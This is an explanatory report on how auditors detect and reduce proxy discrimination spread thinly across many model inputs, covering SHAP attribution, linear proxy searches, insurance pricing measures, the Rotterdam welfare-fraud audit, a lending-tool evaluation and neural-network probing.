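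The method can measure a set of inputs as easily as a single one, which makes it more useful than a ranking for a diffuse proxy. Among linear models in the 200-input example with a squared error no more than 1% above the minimum, the range for any single input includes 1, because dropping that input raises the error by only about 0.3%. When all 200 are shuffled together, the range is about 4.7 to 5.3, so every model this accurate relies on the set. This is unsurprising because the set contains every input. In a real model, the auditor would have to choose which inputs to shuffle.

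## Finding the sets of inputs that carry a gap

An auditor who suspects a diffuse proxy has to look for a set of inputs, but there are too many possible sets to check every one. Some methods avoid the search by starting from the group gap and dividing it among the inputs. Others search the model mathematically, or compare it with a model that can't benefit from inferring the attribute.

### Dividing the gap with SHAP

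To divide a group gap among the inputs, an auditor can average each input's SHAP values within each group and subtract one average from the other:

$$\text{contribution of input } i=\bar{\phi}_i^{\,A}-\bar{\phi}_i^{\,B}$$

These contributions add up exactly to the gap between the groups' average scores. For a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' average values for that input.

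Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, divide gaps in acceptance rates and error rates in a similar way. They note that two inputs can widen a gap by the same amount but call for different remedies. If income raises both men's and women's acceptance rates, but men's more, reducing its role narrows the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status helps men and hurts women, reducing its role lowers men's acceptance rate and raises women's. Under most of the five attribution rules they tried on census income data, age and weekly hours counted against women, while marital status counted against men.

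In the 200-input example, the blind model adds 0.33 points of risk for each yes, and members of A say yes 10 percentage points more often. Each input therefore contributes 0.033 points, only 0.5% of the gap, and the 200 contributions add up to the whole 6.7 points.

The signs are more informative for the two scores that have identical importance charts. When every yes adds a point, each input contributes +0.1 to a gap of 20. When the second 100 inputs subtract points, the first 100 contribute +10 in total and the others −10, so an auditor can see that there is no gap because two large contributions cancel.

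*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) argues that contributions that cancel out can still amount to unequal treatment. Its test trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from people's SHAP values alone. If the classifier does better than guessing, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently. Both 200-input scores would fail this test, with a classifier AUC of about 0.98, because in a linear model each SHAP value is the input on a different scale. The AUC could be just as high if the 200 inputs had tiny weights in a score that depended almost entirely on income. The test can detect that a model uses inputs that reveal the group, but a high AUC doesn't mean those inputs matter much to anyone's score.

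### Who chooses the groups of inputs

An auditor can treat a set of inputs as a single player in the Shapley calculation, adding or withholding all of them at once. In a linear model with interventional Shapley values, the set's credit is the sum of its members' credits. It can differ from that sum in a model where three or more inputs interact.

Grouping combines many negligible contributions into a noticeable one, but someone has to choose the groups. Suppose 150 of the 200 inputs come from purchased alternative data. A lender that treats them as one group would report that alternative data accounts for 75% of the gap. If the lender split them into 15 categories of ten, no category would account for more than 5%. Both reports would be accurate. Grouping inputs by how strongly they correlate wouldn't help here, even though it looks more neutral, because every correlation is about 0.01.

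*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses logic to find, for each decision, a minimal set of facts about the applicant that guarantees that decision, whatever the applicant's other characteristics. If every real person who matches those facts belongs to the same protected group, the explanation counts as proxy discrimination. In an example from German credit data, a man gets a good credit rating partly because he is single and wants to buy a car. No woman in the data is both single and borrowing for a car, so the explanation applies only to men.

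This rule depends on who happens to be in the data, since single women do buy cars. It also requires certainty, which a diffuse proxy never provides. Even someone with 108 yes answers could belong to group B, so the method would find no proxy.

### Searching a linear model

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, developed a search that doesn't require anyone to choose the set. A linear model adds up terms, each an input $X_i$ multiplied by its weight $\beta_i$. They define a component of the model as any sum that includes between none and all of each term:

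$$P=\alpha_1\beta_1X_1+\dots+\alpha_n\beta_nX_n,\qquad 0\le\alpha_i\le 1$$

Fractions matter because half of one term plus all of another may track the attribute more closely than either term or their full sum. A component counts as a proxy if it passes two thresholds:

- **Association** is the squared correlation between the component and the protected attribute.
- **Influence** is the component's variance divided by the variance of the model's output. It adapts Datta and colleagues' measure, which swaps values between people, to numerical outputs.

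Influence can exceed 1 because other parts of the model may cancel much of a component's variation. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05.

In the 200-input example, a single input has an association of 0.01 and an influence of 0.002, so it fails both tests at 0.05. The sum of all 200 has an association of 0.67 and an influence of 1. Any 25 of the inputs together pass both tests, and there are more than $10^{31}$ ways to choose 25. The search would correctly report that the model contains a proxy, but the most influential proxy is the entire model.

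The search is manageable if we picture each term as an arrow, with covariance as the dot product. A component's association with the attribute depends only on the angle between its arrow and the attribute's, and its influence depends only on its length. The arrows within a given angle of the attribute form a cone, and the possible components fill a shape like a slanted box. The most influential proxy is the longest arrow that lies inside both.

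The cone and the box are both convex, so a straight line between any two points in either one stays inside it. But maximising length isn't a convex problem, so software may stop at an arrow that is longer than those nearby but not the longest overall. Yeom and colleagues therefore maximise the sum of the separate terms' lengths, which is at least the length of the combined arrow. This gives a second-order cone program, which standard software solves quickly. They run it once for positive correlations with the attribute and once for negative ones.

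If this overestimate of influence is below the threshold, the model contains no proxy. If it is above, the model may contain one, and the auditor has to calculate the actual influence of the component the software found. In one test, the overestimate was generally three to four times the actual influence. For the 200 inputs it would be 67 times, because adding lengths gives a poor estimate when the arrows point in nearly unrelated directions. The quick version would therefore rarely rule out a proxy in a model with hundreds of weakly correlated inputs.

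The search would also flag the score that has no gap. The first 100 inputs form a component with an association of 0.50 and an influence of about 1, even though the second 100 cancel its effect on the group averages. Yeom and colleagues intend their definition to be stricter than a requirement of equal averages. In their example, a police department "repairs" a racially biased risk model by lowering the scores of some people in the disadvantaged group, which makes the averages equal but leaves the others in that group with unfair scores. That reasoning is less persuasive for the 200-input score, which has the same distribution in both groups.

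### Exempting an input that the business needs

A lender or police force may have a good reason to use an input that correlates with race. Yeom and colleagues let the auditor exempt one such input. A proxy is then excused if it stops being a proxy when the exempt input is removed and its association with the attribute isn't much higher than the exempt input's alone.

The second condition is needed because an input unrelated to race could remove the noise from an exempt input, making the two together a near-perfect proxy. The unrelated input would look harmless if it were tested without the exempt one.

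The method can exempt only one input, and Yeom and colleagues leave extending it to several for future work. Exempting one input would hardly change the result for a diffuse proxy, because the other 199 would still pass both thresholds.

### Two policing datasets

The first test used data on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting as a victim or perpetrator. The researchers didn't have the police department's model, so they fitted a linear model with the same eight inputs to the scores of 290,085 Black and white people. Their model explained about 80% of the variation in the scores.

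The only proxies found for race were weak. Among components with an association of at least 0.01, the highest influence was 0.88. It fell to 0.11 when the minimum association was raised to 0.03, and to below 0.01 when it was raised to 0.05. Gang membership was the input most closely associated with race. Exempting it lowered the strongest proxy's association from more than 0.06 to at most 0.033, so it accounted for much of the proxy use.

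The second test used a deliberately naive model that predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities. The researchers removed the inputs that measured race directly, which left 90, mostly census data. They defined the protected attribute as the percentage of residents who were Black minus the percentage who were white. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the model's predictions.

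One proxy combined 58 of the 90 inputs and had an association of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best single input. Another had an influence of 14.5, because correlated inputs cancelled most of its variation in the full model. Exempting any one input made little difference.

These results show that the search works and takes less than a second, but neither dataset tests it on a proxy spread across many weak inputs. The Chicago model had too few inputs, and in the crime data a single input tracked race closely. A list of 58 inputs out of 90 gives a reviewer little idea of where to start. The method works only on linear models, while many lenders use decision trees.

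### Audits of indirect influence

Other researchers measure an attribute's total influence through all the inputs, without looking for a particular set. In 2018, Adler and colleagues altered the data until the inputs no longer predicted the attribute. They then ran the unchanged model on the altered records and treated the loss of accuracy as the attribute's indirect influence. Their method builds on Feldman and colleagues' technique, which hides an attribute by adjusting each input until its values have the same distribution in every group.

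In the 200-input example, each input would become "yes" for 50% of both groups. Both groups would then average 100 "yes" inputs, the gap would disappear, and the loss of accuracy would reveal the diffuse proxy. But adjusting inputs one at a time misses information found only in their combination. In the earlier example of two answers that match for members of A and differ for members of B, each answer already has the same distribution in both groups, so the adjustment would change neither.

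In 2019, Marx and colleagues tried to capture combinations of inputs that together act as a proxy. They trained a neural network to separate each record into the protected attribute and a remainder unrelated to it, then to rebuild the record from the two. An auditor can change the attribute, rebuild the inputs and see how the model's output changes. The method depends on how accurately the network rebuilds the records, and small errors could hide a proxy made up of faint differences across many inputs.

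Yeom and colleagues measure association and influence separately, whereas Adler and colleagues' measure is a single number. An auditor can learn from that number whether a diffuse proxy affects the model's predictions, but not which inputs form the proxy.

### Averaging the attribute out of an insurance price

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, compare an insurer's prices with prices that don't rely on guessing the protected attribute. To construct such prices, the insurer first trains a model with the attribute as an input. It then calculates what each customer would pay as a member of each group, and averages those prices using the same group weights for everyone:

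$$\text{price}(x)=\sum_d \mu(x,d)\,p(d)$$

Here $\mu(x,d)$ is the expected claim cost for someone with inputs $x$ in group $d$, and $p(d)$ could be the group's share of all customers. A blind model in effect weights the groups differently for each customer, using the probability that the customer belongs to each group given their inputs. These changing weights make the blind price a proxy for the attribute.

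Suppose two groups are equal in size, and expected claims are $\tfrac{1}{2}+x$ for one and 1 higher for the other. Suppose also that $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and equals the probability of being in the more expensive group. The blind price is then $\tfrac{1}{2}+2x$. Averaging the two groups' expected claims with equal weights gives $1+x$, so half of the blind price's slope comes from $x$ predicting the group.

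To measure proxy discrimination, Lindholm and colleagues find the nearest price that avoids it. The acceptable prices also include flat prices and mixtures of flat and averaged ones. The measure is the mean squared difference between the actual price and the nearest acceptable one, divided by the variance of the actual price. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.25 in this example. An auditor can calculate it without knowing how the insurer set its prices, but needs data on group membership and a good model of claims.

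This measure works well for a diffuse proxy. In the 200-input example, group membership alone determines risk, so a model trained with membership doesn't use the 200 answers. Averaging then gives everyone the same price. All the variation in the blind model's prices comes from predicting the group, so the measure is 1. But it would also be 1 for the single-input version, where the group gap is only 0.1 points, so an auditor has to report the gap as well.

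Lindholm and colleagues then divide the measure among the inputs. They calculate how much of the difference between the two prices each input explains by itself, and how much depends on that input once the others are known. Both calculations also work for sets of inputs. A Shapley version gives credits that add up to the total, but it would again give each of the 200 inputs 0.5%.

### Results from motor insurance

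Lindholm and colleagues tested the method on motor policies from a large multinational insurer, with 41,608 claims over 165,511 policy-years. The insurer recorded customers' ethnicity but did not use it for pricing. To protect confidentiality, the researchers replaced the names of the five ethnic groups with numbers. Group 1 made about 0.36 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.23 to 0.26 for the others. The middle column of the table gives the share of price variation that comes from differences between the groups' average prices.

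| Price | Variation between ethnic groups | Proxy discrimination measure |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 8.9% | 0.0092 |
| Blind | 6.4% | 0.0028 |
| Ethnicity averaged out | 5.3% | 0 |

Averaging out ethnicity removed proxy discrimination, as the researchers define it, but left most of the difference between groups. The remaining difference comes from inputs that predict claims within ethnic groups. An insurer could therefore pass a test based on that definition and still charge some groups much more than others.

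Lindholm and colleagues consider the overall value of 0.0028 material, although it looks small. The effect was concentrated among young drivers in group 1. For some customers, the blind model predicted about 0.06 more claims a year than the nearest acceptable price implied, where the portfolio average was 0.25.

Input 17, whose name the insurer kept confidential, received the most credit. One of its five categories covered 17.1% of group 1 but 0.6% to 1.8% of the other groups. That category was roughly 20 times as common in group 1 as among everyone else, around the limit of 19 that Sharma uses to illustrate a test for single inputs, so a careful screen might have caught the input. Two other inputs received negative credit, which suggests that including them reduced proxy discrimination.

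### Direct and proxy effects of each input

*Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination* (Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu, 2026) splits each input's effect on the price into a direct effect and a proxy effect. The method calculates the expected claims for each group from one copy of a customer's record, and the probability that the customer belongs to each group from a second copy. Changing an input in the first copy gives its direct effect, and changing it in the second gives its proxy effect.

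They applied this to gender in a European insurance dataset of about 172,600 records with 11 categorical inputs. Together the inputs predicted gender with an AUC of only 0.62. They changed one input at a time for 1,000 customers. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average predicted claim rate, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. One category was associated with fewer claims but also with being a woman, and women had slightly higher expected claims, so its direct and proxy effects worked in opposite directions.

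In a second dataset, on motor insurance, the proxy effect of age was also small. When the researchers made the relationship between age and gender about ten times stronger, the proxy effect became about ten times larger, as it should.

For a diffuse proxy, the ratio of the two effects is more useful than their size. In the 200-input example, changing an answer in the first copy does nothing because risk depends only on group membership, so each input's small effect on the price is entirely a proxy effect. A ranking by size would make all 200 inputs look unimportant, but the ratio would flag every one.

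### Gillis's objection

These insurance methods rely on a model that correctly separates the effect of the protected attribute from the effects of other inputs. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions*, by Gillis, questions whether machine learning can do this. The paper critiques a related correction in which a lender trains a model with race as an input, so that the weights on other inputs don't include the effect of race, and then scores applicants without using their race.

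Gillis tried this with a lasso on US mortgage data, and the inputs it selected were as unstable as in the Boston simulation. Gillis also argues that algorithms are often built only to predict well, so a lender shouldn't treat their weights as estimates of how race or income affects default. Gillis proposes that law and policy focus instead on what borrowers from minority and other underserved groups actually pay.

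The objection is strongest when a correction depends on individual weights. Averaging over race uses complete predictions, which can stay stable while the weights change. But it can fail if the algorithm splits the effect of race between the race variable and its proxies. If ridge regression assigns half the effect to a proxy, averaging over race removes only the other half. An insurer could check for this by refitting the model within each group, as the Federal Reserve did.

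### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Lighthouse Reports' investigation of Rotterdam's model shows what an auditor can learn with almost complete access. The journalists spent nearly two years obtaining the material, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology* by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. The city provided the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data, which it then accidentally included in the source code of a file of charts.

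The model combined 500 decision trees, and the city investigated the people with the highest scores. The journalists treated the top 10% as flagged. For each of the 315 inputs, they compared the scores of people with and without a characteristic. They then made copies of the data in which everyone had the characteristic or nobody did, left everything else unchanged, and ran the model on each copy.

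The two tests could give quite different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among flagged people as in the data overall. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure fell to 1.09 for people with one child, so most of the difference came from other inputs associated with being a parent. For gender, other inputs partly offset the difference. Women scored 0.01 higher than men on average, but changing only gender produced a difference of almost 0.02.

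Some inputs had to change together, because a person recorded as having no children can't also have two, and nobody can live in several districts at once. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the code and data. These rules helped determine which inputs belonged in a group.

They chose the group of about 20 language inputs by subject. When they changed all of these inputs together, people with poor Dutch were about twice as likely to be flagged, but much of the effect may have come from one input. People who had not passed the city's language requirement were more than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as people who had passed it 720 days earlier, with everything else unchanged. The language inputs therefore included at least one strong input, so they were not a typical diffuse proxy.

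Braun and colleagues couldn't test every combination of 315 inputs, so they also built profiles from their single-input results and from interviews with welfare recipients. One was a migrant worker who spoke Arabic, shared a home with three others and lived in Delfshaven, a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background. Weak Dutch also affected this profile indirectly. Caseworkers often judged that people who had not passed the language requirement would take longer to find work, and they wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with weak Dutch, which slightly raised the score. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as that of a single Dutch man to be flagged.

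These profiles show that effects can accumulate across inputs. But the journalists built them largely from inputs that already mattered individually, so they would probably have missed a set of inputs whose separate effects were tiny.

The biggest gap in the evidence was that the data did not include ethnicity, so the journalists could measure how the model treated people with poor Dutch but not how it treated ethnic groups. National figures supported using language as a stand-in for ethnicity, since people with a non-Western migration background made up 51% of recipients of municipal benefits. Rotterdam refused to provide its own figures. The city accepted that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy.

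The journalists also lacked data on which people had broken the rules, so they couldn't check whether higher scores reflected higher rates of fraud. The training data was unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken the rules, compared with 21% of those the city investigated at random. Only 52 were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Some of the altered records may have described unlikely people, although tests on synthetic data gave mostly similar results.

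Without ethnicity labels, full access to the model wasn't enough to run a joint screen for ethnicity, divide an ethnic gap among the inputs or average ethnicity out. The journalists could find the language inputs because the inputs' names showed what they measured. Rotterdam changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021, but could not eliminate the bias that its own assessments had found.

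## Removing the flagged inputs and measuring what changes

Once a tool has flagged some inputs, the obvious remedy is to delete them, retrain the model and check whether the gap between groups shrinks. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed about US lending said their main way of reducing gaps was to remove one input at a time and retrain.

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, worked with two Stanford researchers to test the tools and the remedy. It published the results in 2022 and updated them in July 2023. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) describe the test as the only one they knew of that was a public, independent evaluation of such tools in consumer lending. The test covered the software of that time and used credit card applications from 2011 and 2012.

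### Eleven tools and 652 inputs

The researchers used credit-bureau records of just over 600,000 credit card applicants. They trained models to predict serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card debt within two years. The records provided 652 inputs, such as late payments, balances and credit limits, but the researchers' own models did not use credit scores, location or estimated income. They estimated race from names and addresses, then compared Black and Hispanic applicants (the minority group) with non-Hispanic white applicants (the majority group).

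They built two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, using 44 inputs selected by lasso. They also built two complex models using all 652 inputs: a larger neural network and a set of boosted trees made with XGBoost. The complex models predicted default better, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.87, against 0.80 and 0.82 for the simple ones. The complex models also had higher adverse impact ratios (0.81 and 0.73, against 0.68 and 0.66) when the approval cut-offs were set for the same target default rate. In the 200-input example, adding inputs widens the gap, but those inputs predict only group membership. Extra inputs in real credit data can also help distinguish good risks from bad within each group.

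Seven companies took part in the study: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six of them and the research team supplied 11 tools, each of which listed the ten inputs most responsible for the gap. Six tools used SHAP. Some of these compared each input's average SHAP value in the two groups, while others combined an input's importance for predicting default with its importance for predicting race. Two used LIME or permutation importance, and three ignored how important an input was to the model.

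Nobody had planted a proxy in the data, so the correct ten inputs were unknown. Blattner and Spiess could only check whether flagged inputs mattered more than random or closely correlated ones. A tool can pass that test without finding the inputs that matter most. The credit bureau also hid the names of some inputs, which made it harder to judge whether a flagged input made sense.

### Equalising one flagged input

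To test a flagged input, the researchers resampled the applicants until the input had about the same distribution in both groups. For example, if the input was the number of bankruptcies, they added majority applicants with bankruptcies until bankruptcies were as common in the majority group as in the minority group. They left the model unchanged and recalculated the adverse impact ratio, counting everyone with a predicted default risk below 10% as approved. The table shows the average increase in the ratio.

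| Model | One flagged input | One random input | Top three flagged inputs | Three random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (44 inputs) | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Small neural network (44 inputs) | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| XGBoost (652 inputs) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Large neural network (652 inputs) | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

In the XGBoost model, equalising a flagged input raised the ratio three times as much as equalising a random one. The difference was smaller in the simple models, where lasso had already discarded most of the weak inputs.

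The type of tool mattered a lot. Across all the models, the single inputs that SHAP-based tools flagged beat the random benchmark 98% of the time, and those that LIME and permutation importance flagged did so 88% of the time. For the three tools that ignored importance, the figure was only 19%. One of these trained a model to predict race and listed the ten inputs that were most useful together. Its poor results fit the distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use.

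These results are good evidence that the better tools find inputs connected with the gap, but weaker evidence that those inputs cause it, because resampling changes which people are in the data. People with several bankruptcies usually have other defaults on record, so adding more of these people shifts all the related inputs at once.

A variant of the 200-input example shows how much this can matter. Suppose all 200 inputs have equal weight and every pair has a correlation of 0.2 within each group. Equalising any one input by resampling would then remove

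$$\frac{1+199\times0.2}{200}\approx 20\%$$

of the gap, although changing that input alone would remove only 0.5%.

### Changing the flagged inputs alone

Blattner and Spiess also changed the flagged inputs without resampling. They moved all ten in the direction that should help minority applicants and left the other inputs unchanged. They then measured the standardised gap, which is the difference between the groups' average predictions divided by the standard deviation of all predictions.

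In the XGBoost model, changing the ten flagged inputs reduced the standardised gap from 0.57 to 0.51 on average, while changing ten random inputs left it at 0.57. The flagged inputs mattered more than random ones, but the effect was small. Equalising one random input by resampling had reduced the gap by 0.10, more than changing all ten flagged inputs. The two tests change inputs by different amounts, so they aren't strictly comparable, but much of the effect of resampling probably came from correlated inputs.

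Changing the flagged inputs also worsened the adverse impact ratio, from 0.63 to 0.51. One difficulty is that in a model built from trees, the same change can lower one person's predicted risk and raise another's. That can't happen in the logistic regression, where changing the ten flagged inputs cut the standardised gap from 0.57 to 0.05. Ten inputs could therefore account for nearly all of the gap in a model with 44 inputs, but little of it in a model with 652.

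### Different tools, different lists

The SHAP-based tools shared an average of 2.1 of their ten flagged inputs in the complex models and 5.5 in the simple ones. Even 2.1 is far more than chance would produce, since two random lists of ten from 652 inputs would share about 0.15 on average. But if an auditor switched from one SHAP-based tool to another for a complex model, about eight of the ten flagged inputs would typically change.

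The three tools that had done best in the earlier tests shared 5.7 of their ten inputs on average in the complex models. That is encouraging, although an auditor without such tests wouldn't know which tools to trust. Applying the same tool to the XGBoost model and the large neural network also produced different lists, with an average of 3.6 inputs in common. This may partly reflect real differences between the models.

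Many disagreements were about near-duplicate inputs. One tool might flag mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late. When Blattner and Spiess sorted the inputs into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement among the SHAP-based tools rose from 2.1 to 3.6 out of ten. Sorting by loan type raised it to 7.2, but this means little because there were only four categories, and agreement rose even for the worst tools, from 0.9 to 3.9.

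Grouping would help less with a diffuse proxy made of unrelated inputs.

### Retraining without the flagged inputs

Two companies recommended inputs to drop from the researchers' models. For XGBoost, dropping the inputs one company recommended narrowed the gap but greatly reduced accuracy, while following the other's recommendation reduced accuracy without narrowing the gap. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a short workshop paper on the same experiments, that the traditional link between finding the drivers of a gap and fixing it "may be less applicable" to machine learning.

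Dropping inputs did sometimes help the logistic regression, partly because the researchers let lasso choose replacements from the remaining inputs. One company's own model also had a much better adverse impact ratio at one approval cut-off after it dropped inputs, but its standardised gap did not improve in the same way.

The 200-input example helps explain why deletion achieves so little. If the lender deletes ten inputs without retraining, the gap falls by 5%, from 6.7 to 6.4 points. When the lender retrains, the algorithm raises the weight on each remaining input from 0.334 to 0.346, because those inputs contain most of the information that the deleted ones did. The gap goes back up to 6.6 points.

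| Inputs deleted | Gap without retraining | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 150 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 190 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Halving the gap requires deleting about 150 of the 200 inputs. A lender that tests deletions one at a time could reasonably conclude that every input is harmless.

The example's inputs are all equally strong, but a good tool might find ten unusually strong inputs in a real model, and deleting those would remove more of the gap. Real inputs are also correlated within groups, which makes deletion even less effective. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01 within each group, deleting ten inputs lowers the gap only from 4.03 to 3.99 points. The example also has no inputs that predict risk for legitimate reasons. All its accuracy comes from guessing the group, so it can't reproduce the worst result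 in the study, where accuracy fell and the gap stayed the same. It also measures the gap in points, while a lender may care more about approval rates.

### Letting software search for a fairer model

A lender can also search directly for a model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap, which lawyers call a less discriminatory alternative. The study included three automated ways to do this. The research team's version, joint optimisation, trains the model to minimise

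$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\times\text{group gap}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the gap more weight, so training with several values produces several models to choose from. One company combined this with adversarial debiasing, in which a second model is trained to predict people's group from the first model's predictions, and training penalises the first model when the second is correct. Another method trained models with many combinations of inputs and settings without using race, and a separate team then measured the gap in each model.

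All three did better than deletion. Their starting XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of majority applicants at a cut-off of 20% predicted risk. The fairest alternatives raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and majority approvals by 2, 0 and 8 points. With these alternatives, lenders would also approve more people who later defaulted. The automated methods could raise the adverse impact ratio by roughly 0.10 while lowering AUC by roughly 0.025.

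The improvements also appeared in a second sample with more people from areas with many Black and Hispanic households. No method was best on every measure of the gap. Blattner and Spiess suspect that each did best on the measure it was designed to improve.

Searching can work better than deletion because it can adjust the weight of every input slightly and let some offset others. Suppose risk in the 200-input example also depended on the number of yes answers a person gave to the first 100 questions minus the number they gave to the second 100. That difference averages zero in both groups, so a search that penalises the gap between groups can keep it and ignore the total count. Deleting inputs can't separate the difference from the total, because every input contributes to both. The search also works without anyone identifying the proxy, so a lender could get a fairer model without learning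 which inputs had contributed to the gap.

Few lenders seem to work this way. Some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1–2% of the best performance. Many lenders avoid using data on race during training because they fear it would count as disparate treatment. Resistance to any loss of accuracy is another obstacle. One interviewee said modellers would call a change of 0.000001 in AUC meaningful. Another asked why a lender would let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it but not accept the same loss to reduce a disparity.

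### Searches and removal tests since 2023

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested models chosen by automated searches on held-out data. The reductions in the gap were statistically significant for every model type and search method on census income data, but not on German credit records, a smaller dataset with a tiny initial gap. A lender searching in good faith may also reject a model that later proves fairer on new data.

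A lender could always object that one more search might find something better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure for establishing that a search has been sufficient. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different types of model as well as versions of one type, and uses mortgage lending as its example. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) studies how a claimant with limited data and little information about a model could determine whether a fairer alternative exists.

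Removing one input at a time is still used as a diagnostic. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) measures how a fairness score changes when each input is removed, and allows for removals that make fairness worse. It then shuffles people's group labels many times to check whether the remaining disparity could be due to chance. This helps guard against overinterpreting small changes, but with a diffuse proxy, the disparity would remain significant whichever single input was removed.

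Instead of deleting inputs, *FairSHAP* (2025) repairs the training data by modifying individual entries whose Shapley values exceed 0.05. This reduced its main measure of unfairness by up to 80% on German credit data and nearly 40% on COMPAS data, but by only about 5% on data with many inputs. The fixed threshold may be part of the reason, because fewer Shapley values exceed it when attribution is spread over many inputs.

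### How fairness constraints change the attributions

A lender that adopts a fairer model may have to review its explanations again. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, trained four types of model on three datasets, with and without a constraint that narrowed differences in error rates between Black people and everyone else. They compared the SHAP rankings using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders.

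| Data | Inputs | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's urinary infections | 7 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| COMPAS | 9 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Bleeding in heart patients | 210 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The constraint changed the neural networks' rankings most and sometimes affected the groups differently. In the bleeding data, the neural network's rank correlation was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.76 for others.

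These data are not enough to conclude that rankings are more stable in models with hundreds of inputs. Before the constraint was applied, the bleeding models had differences in error rates of at most 0.077, compared with 0.29 or more in the other datasets, so the constraint had little to correct. Three of the four types of model also predicted bleeding with an AUC of at least 0.99, which is suspiciously high for something that happened to 2.3% of patients. A high rank correlation across 210 inputs can also hide large changes among the top ten, which a reviewer is most likely to read.

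## Probing the inside of neural networks

A reviewer who finds "relationship status" in a list of inputs can guess what it might reveal. Pixels and words are much harder to review this way. A 320-by-320-pixel chest X-ray gives a model 102,400 inputs, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing without the pixels around it. A word in a CV may suggest the applicant's race only in combination with other words. Auditors of models that process images or text therefore often look for the protected attribute inside the model.

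These models are usually neural networks, which process their inputs in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In DenseNet-121, a network that researchers often use for X-rays, the last list before the output has 1,024 numbers. To score each disease, the final layer multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results.

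### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read an attribute from a network's activations. To look for race in an X-ray network, the auditor runs the network on images from patients whose race is known and saves the activations from one layer. The network itself stays unchanged. The auditor then fits a classifier, usually a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a patient with activations $h$ belongs to a group as

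$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the auditor checks the probe's AUC on patients not used in training. This is a joint screen with activations in place of inputs, so a high AUC shows only that the attribute can be read from the activations. The probe has its own weights, and the network's final layer may combine the same activations in a way that doesn't use the information about race.

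A powerful probe can also succeed through its own learning ability. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To separate the two, they devised control tasks for language models. They gave each distinct word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Nothing in the language links the words to these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

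$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

When Hewitt and Liang used probes to identify parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's label.

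Control tasks also need adapting for audits of people. Memorising a word's label helps a probe because the same word appears again in the test data. Patients in the test data are new, so any probe trained on random patient labels would have an AUC of about 0.5. A better baseline is to train the same probe on a network that had no opportunity to learn about race, as one of the X-ray studies below does.

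### Removing the attribute and watching the output

An auditor can test whether a network uses an attribute by removing it from the activations, running the remaining layers and checking whether the output changes. Elazar and colleagues called this amnesic probing in 2021. They removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's activations and found that a probe's accuracy at detecting a property did not predict how much the model's output depended on it.

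The usual way to remove an attribute is linear erasure. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) changes the activations as little as possible while making their averages the same in every group. A linear probe trained in the usual way then cannot learn to predict the attribute from the activations.

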